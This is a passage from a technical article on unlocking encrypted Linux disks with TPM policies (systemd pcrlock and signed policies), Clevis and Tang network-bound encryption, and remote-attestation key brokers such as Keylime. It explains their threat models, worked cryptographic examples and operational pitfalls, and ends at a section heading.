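A signed policy for PCR 11 doesn't cover the firmware, so a firmware update won't make the key unavailable, but the policy won't detect altered firmware either. With pcrlock, the administrator runs `unlock-firmware-code` and then `make-policy` to remove the firmware from the policy before installing the update. At the next boot, a service can generate predictions from whatever firmware it finds, for use in the next policy. Until that policy is made, any firmware passes, and if the firmware was altered before the predictions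 were generated, the new policy will accept it too.

The manual warns against locking PCRs 1 and 3, which record firmware settings, on hardware the administrator doesn't know well. Some machines measure the processor's voltage or temperature into these PCRs, and no tool can predict those values.

### openSUSE and the lockout problem

openSUSE, a Linux distribution, has used both methods. It began with signed policies in late 2023, with a tool of its own called pcr-oracle to predict the register values. In March 2024, as openSUSE's *FDE in MicroOS and Tumbleweed* records, it released images that prefer pcrlock on new installations if the machine supports it.

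Within two weeks, a user on the mailing list, Andrei Borzenkov, reported a lockout after adding a disk to a virtual machine, which changed the measurements. The TPM no longer released the disk key or the PIN for updating the policy, because the same policy protected both. He called it a "Catch 22". Ludwig Nussel of SUSE agreed that this was "pretty annoying in practice" and told him to remove the stored policy, delete the TPM's keyslot, make new predictions and enrol the disk again.

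Borzenkov thought pcrlock was in this respect a step back from signed policies. With a signed policy, whoever has the private key can sign the new values and the existing seal works again. With pcrlock and a hidden PIN, the owner has to enrol every disk again, and a removable disk may not even be attached when he does. He also predicted that if someone added a disk to a running server, the next unattended restart, months later, would fail. openSUSE's developer disagreed. He considered it a security gain that unsealing now depended on two things inside the local TPM, the storage root key and the NV index, though he accepted that usability had suffered.

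I don't think the two conflicted, since they were judging different things, and a PIN the owner knows removes most of the difficulty.

The pcrlock option `--recovery-pin=show` displays the generated PIN, and `--recovery-pin=query` lets the owner choose one. Either way, the owner can repair every disk bound to the policy by rewriting it once. openSUSE's *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (March 2026) describes pcrlock as the distribution's default wherever the TPM supports it, and gives rollback as the reason it suits openSUSE better.

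### Rollback

A signature doesn't expire, so the TPM can release the key to vulnerable boot files months after the owner has installed a fix. In the attack openSUSE describes, an intruder copies the kernel, the initrd and the signature file from the unencrypted boot partition and waits for someone to publish a vulnerability in that version. The intruder then puts the old files back and the server boots them. The TPM finds a valid signature and releases the key, and the intruder exploits the vulnerability.

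With pcrlock, the old image can't unseal the key once the server has removed that image from the stored list. Restoring an old policy file to the boot partition doesn't change this, because the digest that determines access is stored inside the TPM. An old image that the owner keeps in the list as a fallback can still unseal the key.

*Brave New Trusted Boot World* proposed a remedy for signed policies based on a TPM counter, a stored number that can go up but never down. Each signature would also name a range, and the TPM would accept the signature only while the counter was within it. In the article's example, a distribution finds a serious hole in version 5.1 and fixes it in 5.3:

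| Image | Counter range in the signature |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | 100 to 120 |
| 5.2 | 100 to 121 |
| 5.3 | 121 to 122 |

Version 5.3 must raise the counter to 121 before it can unlock the disk. After that, version 5.1 can never unlock it again, but 5.2 still works as a fallback. The fix protects a server only after 5.3 has booted there once, so a thief who took the server before then can still start 5.1 and unlock the disk.

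systemd hadn't implemented the counter when the article appeared in 2022. openSUSE's account from 2026 names only a cruder solution, which is to generate a new signing key and enrol every disk again.

### Who holds the signing key

Anyone with the private key can approve any PCR 11 value for every disk enrolled under that key. If the key leaks, the owner has to replace it and re-enrol those disks. If the owner loses it, the servers still start their existing images, but he can't approve a new one.

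*Brave New Trusted Boot World* assumes that a vendor uses each signing key for only one operating system and keeps it in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key. A key shared between operating systems would let one system's images unlock another's disks. By 2025, systemd-measure could work with such modules and prepare the values offline.

openSUSE's first scheme did something else. Each server generated its own key pair and kept the private key in /etc on the same machine. A thief with only the drive can't read it there, because the disk is encrypted. An intruder who gains full control of the running server can copy it, sign a policy for an altered initrd and regain the disk key at a later boot. pcrlock has a similar exposure, since the same intruder can ask it to add his initrd to the list. He has to make that change on the server, though, whereas a copied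 key remains useful to him elsewhere. Only a signing key that never reaches the server denies him both.

### Vendor signatures or a lockdown at installation

In *systemd & TPM in 2025*, the slides for a conference talk, Poettering (2025) argues for measured boot as the main protection and Secure Boot as an add-on. In his approach, the system records its state at installation and locks the disk to that state, and later changes are approved locally. He considers this more democratic because an owner who changes a few lines of code doesn't need a new Secure Boot signature. He also thinks Secure Boot gives limited protection because its certificates cover a very wide range of software and its list of forbidden programs grows slowly. He notes that others, including his employer, see this very differently.

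There is also a good case for vendor signatures. If someone altered the firmware before delivery, running pcrlock at installation records the altered version as the expected one. A vendor's signature lets the machine check the image against a reference prepared elsewhere. It also scales better, since one signature serves thousands of servers and none of them has to predict measurements.

But a signed policy for PCR 11 depends on Secure Boot. The firmware leaves PCR 11 at zero for systemd-stub to extend, so another boot program could extend it with the genuine image's digests and then run its own kernel. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* acknowledges this risk and suggests enrolling the vendor's own Secure Boot keys, where possible, to make such impostors harder to prepare. A kernel command line from outside the image is a second gap. According to the article, the stub ignores it if Secure Boot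 is on and uses it if Secure Boot is off. Using it changes PCR 12 but not PCR 11.

pcrlock can cover both gaps, because the firmware records the impostor in PCR 4 before starting it, and the default selection includes PCRs 4, 7 and 12. This makes it attractive to require both policies. The TPM offers no direct way to do so: PolicyAuthorize and PolicyAuthorizeNV each erase the session's digest before writing their own result, so the final digest reflects only the last command. Poettering's solution is to split the key. systemd seals one share under the signed policy and the other under the pcrlock policy, and it can open the keyslot only with both.

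A split key can be recovered only if the boot image is both signed by the vendor and on the local list, so an old signed image fails once it is removed from the list. An intruder with full control of the running server could still add an impostor boot program to the list and have it imitate the vendor's measurements, unless Secure Boot blocks the program. A problem with either half of the key can also lock the owner out. That risk seems acceptable for a data-centre server with a remote console, but someone with a single machine in a distant location may prefer to use the signed policy alone, with Secure Boot on.

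### Updates to systemd itself

Both methods rely on software that is still changing. In April 2024 an openSUSE developer expected pcrlock to become stable in systemd 257, but the systemd 259 manual still called it experimental.

At least one user also had trouble with version 259. In *Systemd v259 breaks TPM 2.0, all services error on boot*, NotMyTpm (2025) reported that three services failed at the first restart after the update. Two set up the TPM's storage root key, and the third measures the machine's product identifier. The error code indicated an authorisation failure during the creation of a primary key. The machine had an Intel firmware TPM, and updating the firmware didn't help. Nobody in the thread found the cause. The user had no disk bound to the TPM, so the report doesn't show that 259 locked anyone out. systemd's *CHANGES WITH 260* (2026) lists a database of quirks in particular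 TPM models and a command that identifies the chip. These should make such faults easier to trace, though the notes don't mention this one.

Upgrading to systemd 261, released in June 2026, can leave a disk locked if its policy requires a literal PCR 1 value. According to Linuxiac's *Systemd 261 Lands with Cloud IMDS, TPM, and Network Updates*, systemd-boot and systemd-stub now measure certain hardware descriptions into PCR 1 on machines whose firmware doesn't, which changes that value. The same release added a "boot secret" for machines without a TPM. Systemd derives it from a variable that the firmware stores permanently, according to Help Net Security's *The systemd 261 release brings a software TPM, new OS installer* (2026). The secret gives these machines some key material, but no TPM checks the boot before releasing it.

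Version 262 followed on 22 September. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) lists better TPM-backed encryption among its changes. systemd-cryptenroll gained an assistant for enrolling a disk at first boot, according to Linux Adictos' *systemd 262 llega con importantes mejoras para contenedores*. The first release candidate for version 263 appeared on 27 November. According to Linux Journal's *systemd Enters the Rust Era With Version 263-rc1*, it doesn't fundamentally change how Linux boots.

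### Recovery keys

A server needs a recovery key, which unlocks the disk without depending on predictions. The pcrlock recovery PIN is a separate secret that only permits a new policy and can't unlock the disk, so an owner who uses pcrlock should store both the key and the PIN away from the server.

A recovery key unlocks the disk regardless of the boot state, so anyone who finds it can unlock the disk too. Each additional passphrase increases this risk. In 2024, openSUSE's images had both a recovery key and an ordinary password by default. When Borzenkov asked whether that was one too many, the developer agreed and said he planned to drop the password.

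The key is most at risk when someone types it. A server stops at the same prompt whether an update changed the boot files or an intruder replaced the initrd, and an altered initrd can save whatever the administrator enters. An administrator who didn't expect the lockout should boot from a trusted medium and compare the boot files with known good copies before entering the key. Altered firmware could make even that comparison unreliable, so if tampering with the firmware is a concern, it is safer to move the drive to another machine and unlock it there.

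## Releasing the key only on the home network: Clevis and Tang

A TPM stays with its server, so it also unlocks the disk for a thief who takes the whole machine. Network-bound disk encryption deals with this by making the key depend on a second machine that stays on the home network. Linux systems usually do this with Clevis on the machine with the encrypted disk and Tang on the key server.

The case for this arrangement is that location is a good test of whether a restart is legitimate, since a server that restarts in its own rack probably should unlock and one that starts up in a stranger's garage should not. Oracle's *About Network-Bound Disk Encryption* explains that a disk removed and started outside the trusted network stays encrypted unless someone enters the passphrase. Encryption also helps with retired drives. Red Hat's *NBDE (Network-Bound Disk Encryption) Technology* points out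 that data centres replace disks all the time and that wiping them is slow and sometimes impossible, whereas they can discard an encrypted disk without wiping it. Because Tang doesn't use PCRs, kernel and firmware updates can't lock the disk by changing a PCR value.

People who hold this view also don't want a central service that stores everybody's keys. The older way to unlock disks over a network is key escrow, in which a server keeps each machine's key and sends it back on request. Tang's predecessor, Deo, improved on this by decrypting keys for its clients without storing them. But as Tweedale explains in *Introduction to Tang and Clevis*, the Deo server still learned each key when it decrypted it. Nathaniel McCallum of Red Hat then found a protocol in which only the client learns the key. After review and refinement, this became the McCallum-Relyea exchange that Tang uses.

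### The McCallum-Relyea exchange

The exchange is a variation on Diffie-Hellman, a standard method for computing a secret shared by two parties from public messages. Tang runs it on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them. Capital letters here are private numbers, and small letters are points. If g is a fixed public point, gS means g added to itself S times. A computer can calculate gS from S quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to get S back from gS when the numbers are large.

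When Tang first starts, it picks a random S and publishes the point s. When an administrator binds a disk to this server, Clevis picks a random C and calculates two more points:

```
s = gS          Tang's public key
c = gC          the client's value
K = sC = gSC    the key
```

Clevis also generates a random passphrase for a new keyslot and encrypts that passphrase with K. It writes the encrypted passphrase, c and the server's address to a token in the LUKS2 header, then discards K and C. The disk now holds gS and gC, and calculating gSC from those two points alone is as hard as breaking Diffie-Hellman.

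The Tang server can still calculate K, since cS = gCS, so the simplest way to recover the key would be for the client to send c and receive K. Scherf's *Securing Automated Decryption* shows this version first and marks it insecure. The key crosses the network unencrypted, an eavesdropper who has recorded c can use it to obtain K, and the server learns both c and K.

Clevis avoids all three problems by disguising c. At each boot it picks a new random number E and adds gE to c before sending it:

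```
x = c + gE      the client sends x
y = xS          the server replies with y
K = y − sE      the client removes the disguise
```

The last line gives the right key because the terms containing E cancel:

```
y      = (gC + gE)S = gCS + gES
sE     = gSE
y − sE = gCS = K
```

With K the client decrypts the passphrase, opens the keyslot and gets the volume key. It then no longer needs E.

#### The same steps with small numbers

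The exchange also works with whole numbers modulo a prime, which are easier to follow than curve points. Adding points becomes multiplying numbers, multiplying a point by a private number becomes raising to a power, and subtracting becomes dividing. This example uses the prime p = 23 and g = 5, with S = 6, C = 15 and E = 3.

```
Binding the disk
s = 5^6  mod 23 = 8
c = 5^15 mod 23 = 19
K = 8^15 mod 23 = 2

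Restarting
5^E = 5^3     mod 23 = 10
x   = 19 × 10 mod 23 = 6
y   = 6^6     mod 23 = 12
s^E = 8^3     mod 23 = 6
K   = 12 / 6         = 2
```

(That x and s^E are both 6 is a coincidence of the small prime.)

If the next restart uses E = 4, the client sends 7, the server replies with 4, and the client divides by 8^4 mod 23 = 2, which again gives K = 2. The server has now received 6 and 7, but it cannot link them to one machine from these numbers alone, because any other value of c could have produced the same 6 with a suitable E. With a prime this small, anyone could find S by trying 22 exponents, but the curves used in practice have far too many to try.

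### What the traffic reveals

| Who | Values available | Can he calculate K? |
|---|---|---|
| Client during boot | s, c, E, x, y | Yes |
| Operator of the Tang server | S, s, x, y | Only if he also gets c |
| Eavesdropper on the network | s, x, y | No |
| Someone with the disk alone | s, c | Only with the server's help |

The exchange doesn't need TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, because an eavesdropper can't recover K from it. E is random, so x is equally likely to be any point whatever c is. A recording of x and y therefore contains no information about c, and without c nobody can compute K, even if they later obtain S. An attacker who changes the server's reply makes the client calculate a wrong key, so the disk stays locked but the attacker learns nothing.

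Red Hat's *Network-Bound Disk Encryption (NBDE)*, a chapter in the documentation for its OpenShift server-cluster platform, states that encrypting the traffic between Clevis and Tang has no significant security advantage. With TLS, a restart can also fail because the client rejects the server's certificate. Red Hat adds that an attacker who can listen on this network could usually send requests to Tang directly, which is easier than analysing recorded traffic.

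When binding the disk, by contrast, the client must get the genuine s. An impostor on the network could send his own public key and, if he later obtained the disk header, calculate K without contacting the real server. Tang signs the list of keys it publishes, but a new client has no earlier signature to compare, so Clevis shows the fingerprint of the signing key and asks the administrator whether to trust it. ManKier's copy of the Clevis manual page *clevis-encrypt-sss* says that the `-y` option skips this check and is useful in automated deployments. An automated script can still be safe if it contains the expected fingerprint or a copy of the key list that the administrator fetched over a trusted path.

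With such a copy, Clevis can bind a disk while the Tang server is unreachable, since this step uses only the public key.

### How Tang compares with key escrow

Red Hat's OpenShift chapter compares three methods by six criteria. Its column for the TPM refers to a TPM used without Clevis.

| Criterion | Key escrow | TPM | Clevis and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against theft of one disk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
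| Protects against theft of the whole server | Yes | No | Yes |
| Server can restart without the network | No | Yes | No |
| No periodic change of keys | No | Yes | No |
| Key never crosses the network | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works with OpenShift | No | Yes | Yes |

Escrow and Tang score the same on theft, network dependence and the need to change keys. Tang scores better in two rows. One is about Red Hat's own product and has nothing to do with security, so on these criteria the case against escrow depends on the other row, which is about keys crossing the network.

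An escrow server has to authenticate its clients, because otherwise any machine could fetch any key, and it has to encrypt every connection. The project's own description, latchset's *Tang*, argues that TLS gives attackers a large amount of code to search for flaws. It cites Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let outsiders read memory from servers using a common TLS library. An escrow server also stores something new for each client, so its owner needs frequent backups and has to guard them as carefully as the server. A Tang server stores only its own keys, so a backup stays complete until someone changes those keys, however many clients join.

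But Red Hat's criteria leave out access control and auditing, which escrow handles better. *Network Bound Encryption for Data-at-Rest Protection*, a set of slides by McCallum from the time of Deo, lists both as advantages of escrow and names their limits as the drawbacks of his own exchange. If a server goes missing, the operator of an escrow service can delete that server's key without affecting the others, whereas the operator of a Tang server has no per-server record to delete.

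Scherf's slides announced optional identifiers for each bound client, a partial remedy that would make revocation possible but give up anonymity. The interface that latchset describes doesn't include these identifiers. It has two requests for fetching public keys and one for recovery, and the recovery request contains only x and the name of the server key to use.

### Client identity and boot state

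Tang replies to any valid x with xS. It doesn't check which machine sent the request or what software that machine is running. As Red Hat warns, any node that can reach the Tang servers can decrypt its own disks and any others bound to the same servers.

If an employee copies a server's drive and connects the copy to a laptop on the same network, the laptop can read c from the header, complete the exchange and get K. latchset considers it vital that the client protect c, and suggests file permissions or a TPM. File permissions don't protect c on a root disk, because anyone holding the drive can read its header.

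Under one of Red Hat's recovery procedures, if a site loses its connection to the Tang servers, a technician can copy the Clevis data from the disk header and send it to a colleague on the Tang network, who decrypts it and returns the passphrase. The disk never leaves the site. An intruder with a copied header and control of one computer on the Tang network could recover the passphrase the same way.

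Tang also doesn't check whether someone has altered the server. If an intruder replaces the initrd and leaves the machine in its rack, the new initrd can send a valid request and get the key. A live system on a USB stick can do the same if it reads the token. Key brokers address this case by checking boot state before they release a key. Combining Tang with the Clevis TPM pin can also address it if the pin covers the right registers.

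The protection therefore depends on which machines can reach Tang. Red Hat recommends blocking access from guest and public networks and from any network socket in an unsecured part of the building, and keeping production and development networks apart. The sample output in Red Hat's *NBDE Tang Server Operator*, a guide to running Tang inside OpenShift, shows the Tang server with a public internet address. An owner who copied that set-up without restricting access would get almost no protection against theft, since a stolen machine could unlock its disk over any internet connection.

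A virtual private network (VPN) can cause the same problem. If a server opens its own tunnel to the Tang network during boot, it needs the tunnel's credentials before the root disk is unlocked. The credentials therefore have to be in the initrd or elsewhere on the unencrypted part of the drive, where anyone who steals the machine can read them. It is safer to end the tunnel at a router that stays on the site.

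Red Hat suggests collecting Tang's logs centrally and looking for recovery requests that don't coincide with a restart or maintenance. This can catch a careless intruder. The log shows the time and network address of each request, but x doesn't reveal which disk the request was for, so a laptop decrypting a copied drive looks like any other client in the log.

### Tang's private key and how to replace it

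Someone who has both the disk header and S can read c from the header and calculate K = cS without the network or the disguise. In the small example this is 19^6 mod 23, which is 2. The same S works for every disk bound to that key.

No central service stores the disk keys, but the Tang server stores a private key that anyone with the disks' headers can use to recover all of them. Against an attacker who has both, Tang is no better than escrow. Red Hat tells owners to protect backups of the key directory, /var/db/tang, as they would protect anything that can decrypt every host's boot disk.

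Tang has had at least two flaws that exposed its private keys. Versions 8 to 10 leaked them, and Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-4076 log* rates that flaw as high in severity and lists it as remotely exploitable and fixed in version 11. Red Hat's entry for the same flaw, *CVE-2021-4076 tang* (Arunesh, 2021), rates it as medium. McDermott (2023), in *Race condition in key creation and key rotation exposes private keys*, reported that versions before 14 could expose the keys while creating or replacing them. Updating Tang fixes these flaws but doesn't make a leaked key secret again, so owners who ran an affected version where others could exploit it should also have replaced the keys.

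Replacing them, which the manuals call rotation, takes three steps:

1. The administrator generates new keys on the Tang server and renames the old key files so that their names start with a dot. Tang then stops offering the old keys to new clients but still answers recovery requests for them.
2. He rebinds every client. The command `clevis luks report` detects that the server has new keys, and `clevis luks regen` creates a new passphrase for the keyslot and protects it under the new key.
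3. Once every client has moved, he deletes the old key files.

Deleting the old keys too early prevents the remaining clients from unlocking their disks automatically, and a client without another Tang server or a passphrase loses its data. Red Hat says that an OpenShift node that loses power during rebinding, in step 2, may not start again, and its owner then has to reinstall it.

Rotation is also the closest thing to revocation that Tang offers. After a machine is stolen, Red Hat recommends rotating the server's keys and rebinding all the other clients. The stolen disk then stays locked even if the thief later gets into the network, but only if the owner has deleted the old S from the server and every backup.

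Rebinding comes too late if someone already has a copy of both the header and S. They can still use the old keyslot in that copy to get the volume key, which rebinding doesn't change. In this case, Red Hat advises taking the machine offline and re-encrypting the disk, and notes that reinstalling is slower but easier to automate and test.

### Several servers, or a server and a TPM

With a single Tang server, one failed power supply can keep all of a site's disks locked. Clevis can spread the key over several servers with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them, the threshold, is enough to restore it.

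For a threshold of two, the method draws a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, again modulo 23. Clevis would pick a random slope, say 5, and calculate three points on the line:

```
f(n) = 7 + 5n mod 23
f(1) = 12
f(2) = 17
f(3) = 22
```

Each of these numbers is one share, and any two points determine the line. The first and third give a slope of (22 − 12) / 2 = 5, so the secret is 12 − 5 = 7. With only one point, every secret from 0 to 22 remains equally possible, because some slope fits each of them. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

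Clevis does this with a large random key and encrypts each share through another pin. For three Tang servers, it goes through the McCallum-Relyea exchange separately with each and uses each resulting K for one share. The letters stand for the servers' addresses:

```
{"t":2, "pins":{"tang":[{"url":"A"},{"url":"B"},{"url":"C"}]}}
```

The value t is the threshold. At boot, the client needs replies from any two of the three.

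#### How much availability this buys

Suppose each server is up 99% of the time and they fail independently. Automatic unlocking works when all three are up or when exactly two are:

```
all three up      0.99^3             = 0.970299
exactly two up    3 × 0.99^2 × 0.01  = 0.029403
two or more up                         0.999702
```

That is 99.97%, which leaves about 2.6 hours a year when a restarting machine would have to wait, compared with 88 hours for one server. The threshold also determines how many private keys an attacker with the disk header has to steal.

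| Policy | Enough servers up | Private keys an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 99% | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 99.9999% | Any 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.97% | Any 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 97.03% | All 3 |

A threshold of one gives the best availability, but each added server is then another place to steal a key that is enough on its own. Requiring two of three servers gives better availability and better protection against key theft than a single server.

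The weak assumption is that the servers fail independently. If all three are behind one switch that is down 0.1% of the time, availability falls to 99.87%, or about 11 hours of downtime a year, mostly because of the switch.

The last column holds only if the servers also have different keys. An administrator can copy one key to several Tang servers behind a single address. Red Hat's OpenShift chapter recommends this for small environments, where it makes scaling and rotation easier. CentOS's *tang(8)* manual page advises against it because each copy is another chance for the key to leak. With a shared key, a threshold of two adds no protection against theft, since one stolen S decrypts all the shares.

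Separate keys make enrolment harder. A feature request in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a cluster whose nodes should unlock with three of six Tang servers. But all six had to be reachable during installation, which maintenance or network rules could prevent. The remedy was to supply the servers' public keys in advance.

#### Requiring both the TPM and Tang

The same pin can combine a TPM pin with a Tang pin. With a threshold of two, the disk opens only if the server's own TPM unseals one share and the Tang server helps recover the other. This protects the disk if the server is stolen and taken off-site, where the Tang share can't be recovered, or if the drive is copied and used in a laptop on the office network, which lacks the TPM share. The disk stays locked if the Tang server is unreachable. If the TPM pin includes PCRs, the disk also stays locked when one of those registers changes,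 so updates can again prevent it from opening.

To require both the TPM and Tang, an administrator has to put both pins in one policy. Binding the disk to each separately creates two keyslots, and either one can unlock the disk alone.

There is a similar trap when the owner wants the TPM and two of three Tang servers. Listing all four pins with a threshold of three looks right, but three Tang servers would then satisfy the policy without the TPM. He has to put the Tang servers into a group of their own:

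```
{"t":2, "pins":{
  "tpm2":{"pcr_bank":"sha256", "pcr_ids":"7"},
  "sss":{"t":2, "pins":{"tang":[{"url":"A"},{"url":"B"},{"url":"C"}]}}
}}
```

The outer threshold now requires both the TPM and the group, and the inner threshold requires two servers from the group. PCR 7 is a placeholder for whichever registers suit the server.

### Where to put the Tang servers

Tang needs very little hardware. According to Scherf, it can handle more than 2,000 requests a second, and latchset describes installations on OpenWrt, an operating system for home routers. The owner can therefore choose where to put the Tang server based on the location's security and network connections.

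The first requirement is to keep S away from the disks it protects. For cloud servers, Red Hat's *Configuring automated unlocking of encrypted volumes by using policy-based decryption* warns that a Tang server in the same cloud may have its private key on the same physical disk as its clients' headers, so that one disk would be enough to decrypt the data. It recommends running Tang on separate infrastructure. In a company's own building, a small machine in another locked room provides that separation. If the Tang server is in the same rack as the disks, a thief who takes the whole rack gets both the private key and the headers.

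For a two-out-of-three policy, it seems sensible to put two Tang servers in different rooms of the site and a third elsewhere. The site can then restart when its outside connection is down, or when one local server has failed but the connection works. With one local server and two remote ones, every restart would depend on the outside connection.

### Restarting after a power failure

After a power failure at the whole site, everything that the exchange uses has to come up before any disk can open:

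1. The switches, and any routers or firewalls between the clients and Tang.
2. The service that assigns network addresses (DHCP) and the one that translates names (DNS), unless the clients have fixed addresses and find Tang by number.
3. Enough Tang servers to meet the threshold.
4. The clients.

Nobody has to switch the machines on in this order. According to Red Hat, a client that can't reach Tang keeps trying indefinitely, so it unlocks whenever the rest is ready. But the owner has to avoid a circular dependency, in which something in the first three steps needs Tang to start. A common form would be a Tang server in a virtual machine on a host whose own disk needs Tang. A DNS server with a Tang-bound disk has the same effect if the clients look up Tang by name. The problem can go unnoticed for years, because when machines restart one at a time, the others are always running. Red Hat's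 rule is not to run Tang on the cluster it unlocks.

The Tang server's own disk can be left unencrypted so that the site restarts unattended, but then whoever steals the machine gets S. A TPM can unlock an encrypted disk, but a thief who takes the whole machine takes the TPM too. Red Hat says that requiring a person to be present when Tang starts can be beneficial because the key is so sensitive, though the site then stays down after a power failure until someone enters the passphrase. Two sites can also unlock each other's Tang servers, as long as they don't both lose power at the same time.

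The clients need a working network inside the initrd, which an ordinary Linux boot doesn't require. On Red Hat's systems, the generic initrd that Clevis prepares may not bring up the network by itself. The kernel option `rd.neednet=1` makes it do so, and a server with a fixed address must also have that address in its initrd or on its kernel command line. Binding the disk succeeds without these settings, so a missing one causes no trouble until the first restart. It is better to do that restart on purpose, while someone is at the console.

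Before a planned outage, an administrator can display the Clevis keyslot's passphrase with `clevis luks pass` and give it to an on-site technician, then replace it with `clevis luks regen` when the network is back. In an unplanned outage, only a recovery key created beforehand will help.

If Tang starts and finds no keys in its directory, it generates new ones and begins to serve them. This default is convenient during initial setup, but it can turn a short outage into a long one. After a power failure, the storage that holds the keys may come up later than Tang does. Every existing client then fails to unlock although the server appears healthy, and any machine enrolled in the meantime binds itself to the wrong key. Red Hat suggests preventing Tang from starting without its existing keys, so that it waits for an administrator.

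## Releasing the key only after remote attestation: key brokers

A TPM releases the disk key even if a thief takes the whole server and boots it unchanged, and Tang replies to any machine on its network. With remote attestation, the server must first send signed measurements of its hardware and software to a verifier on another computer. A service called a key broker releases the key only if those measurements satisfy a policy.

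The main advantage of a key broker is that the decision to release a key is made on a different machine from the one that might be stolen. If a server is stolen, its TPM policy goes with it, and a Tang operator would have to replace the Tang server's keys and rebind every other client to lock it out. A broker's operator only has to delete the stolen server's record. The broker then won't release a key to that server, even if it boots correctly and is reconnected to its home network.

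A broker can also report why it refused to release a key. A TPM compares two hashes and returns an error if they differ, whereas a verifier receives the event log and can identify which file changed. A broker can record which machine received which key and when, while Tang logs only a time and a network address.

Companies that license AI models have another reason to release keys only after remote attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a deadlock among the model's owner, the hardware operator and the customer whose data the model processes, none of whom can safely trust the other two. A TPM or a Tang server doesn't help the owner much, because the operator normally controls both. The owner needs to set his own condition for releasing the key, one the operator can't waive.

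### The exchange with a physical server

On a physical server, the evidence comes from the TPM. The verifier must first confirm that the TPM is real, because an intruder could simulate one in software, extend it with the right digests and sign a report that looks correct.

Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), for which the manufacturer normally issues a certificate. The TPM signs its reports with a separate attestation key (AK), so the registering service must check that both keys belong to the same TPM. It usually does this by sending a challenge, a random value encrypted so that only a TPM holding both the private half of the EK and that AK can recover it. If the server returns proof that it recovered the value, the AK belongs to the same TPM as the EK.

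Keylime, an open-source attestation system for Linux machines, uses both of these keys. According to Keylime's overview, its agent, the program on the server, creates a new AK every time it starts and sends it along with the EK. The EK still identifies the server when the AK changes.

With the AK registered, a request for a disk key can go like this:

1. The broker sends a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce.
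2. The server creates a temporary key pair. The private half stays in its memory, and the public half is T.
3. The TPM produces a quote, a signed statement of its PCR values that also covers *n* and T.
4. The server sends the quote, T, the PCR values and the event log.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, repeats the extends in the log and compares the logged digests with reference values, the digests that it expects from approved software.
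6. The broker consults its policy on whether this server, in this state, may have this key.
7. It encrypts the key for T and sends it. Only the holder of the private half can decrypt it.

In simplified form, the quote looks like this:

```
quote = Sign_AK( H(n || T) || PCR list || H(PCR values) )
```

H is a hash function and the double bar joins values, as before. The server's software can choose what goes into the first field, but the TPM fills in the PCR part from its own registers. The TPM also won't let an attestation key sign data that software has forged to look like a quote. So an intruder who has altered the server's initrd can't change the PCR values in the quote. The intruder can send the verifier any event log, but the log has to reproduce those values.

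The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the intruder could record a quote from an untampered boot, alter the server and send the old quote whenever the broker requested attestation.

### Why the quote has to cover the temporary key

If T were missing from the quote, every check could succeed and the key could still go to the wrong machine.

Suppose an intruder controls server A, while server B in the same rack is uncompromised. A contacts the broker, claims to be B and receives the nonce *n*. A then requests a quote from B over *n* and sends it to the broker with A's own public key. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the PCR values are good, because the quote came from B. The broker therefore encrypts the disk key for A and logs the release as going to B.

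An ordinary TLS connection doesn't prevent this, because it protects the traffic between A and the broker only from eavesdroppers, and A is one of the connection's endpoints.

With T in the quote, A can't obtain the key that the broker releases. If A substitutes its own public key, H(n || T) no longer matches and the broker refuses the request. If A forwards B's public key, the broker encrypts its reply for B, and A can't read it.

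This still depends on B quoting only public keys that it created. An attacker who gains full control of B after it has booted can have the TPM sign a quote over a key they chose, and the boot-time registers will still hold the expected values. On a server with a unified kernel image, the verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only the PCR 11 value from the initrd phase, which the running system can no longer quote.

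### Keylime's split key

Keylime can split a decryption key so that its verifier holds only one share. According to Keylime's *Secure Payloads*, the administrator's tool encrypts a file, the payload, and sends it to the agent with the other share, the u_key. The verifier sends its share, the v_key, only after the server has passed its checks.

A simple way to split a key like this is exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. With a key of only four bits:

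```
key    K           = 1011
share  U (random)  = 0110
share  V = K xor U = 1101
```

The agent recovers K by combining U and V. If K is four bits long, an intruder who breaks into the verifier and steals V still can't rule out any of the sixteen possible values of K, because each one matches some U. A real key has at least 2^128 possible values. To learn K, the intruder also needs something from the server or the administrator.

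The payload can contain the passphrase of an encrypted disk. The agent writes the decrypted payload only to an in-memory directory, so it is lost when the power goes off. By default, the agent then runs a script from the payload, and this script could open the disk. Since the agent normally runs on a system that has already started, this method suits a separate data disk better than the root disk. For example, the server's own TPM could open the root disk, and the passphrase from Keylime could open a second disk that holds the model files.

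Keylime's verifier keeps requesting quotes after it releases the key. It can also read a log from the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which records hashes of programs and other files as the system uses them. If a server boots an unauthorised kernel or runs a program that isn't on the allowlist, the verifier can sign a revocation notice and send it to all the agents.

In one example in the documentation, the offending server deletes its own SSH key when it receives the notice, but the documentation warns that a compromised server may ignore the notice. The notice is useful because other machines can block the server at their firewalls or remove it from their lists of trusted clients, and a storage server could stop sending it files.

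### Evidence from a confidential VM

The discussion so far assumes that the broker checks the whole physical server. Much of the newer work on model weights uses confidential VMs, virtual machines whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host computer can't read it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The evidence still goes to a verifier with a nonce, but it describes the VM rather than the whole server.

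| | TPM quote from a physical server | Evidence from a confidential VM with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs it | The TPM | The processor; the GPU signs its own report |
| What it describes | The boot of the whole machine, from the firmware up | The VM's initial contents and security settings; the GPU's firmware and mode |
| Effect of an altered host kernel | Changes the PCR values | None |
| Measurements after the start | Software extends PCRs | TDX has registers that software can extend; SEV-SNP has one launch measurement |

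The third row is intentional. On a physical server, the operating system's administrator can read the disk key from memory, so the verifier has to examine that operating system. The host can't read a confidential VM's memory, so its administrator can update the host's kernel without the model owner's approval. The owner approves the small system inside the VM. That approval doesn't automatically cover a disk that the host attaches afterwards, and some confidential VMs have accepted altered LUKS2 headers.

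### Trustee

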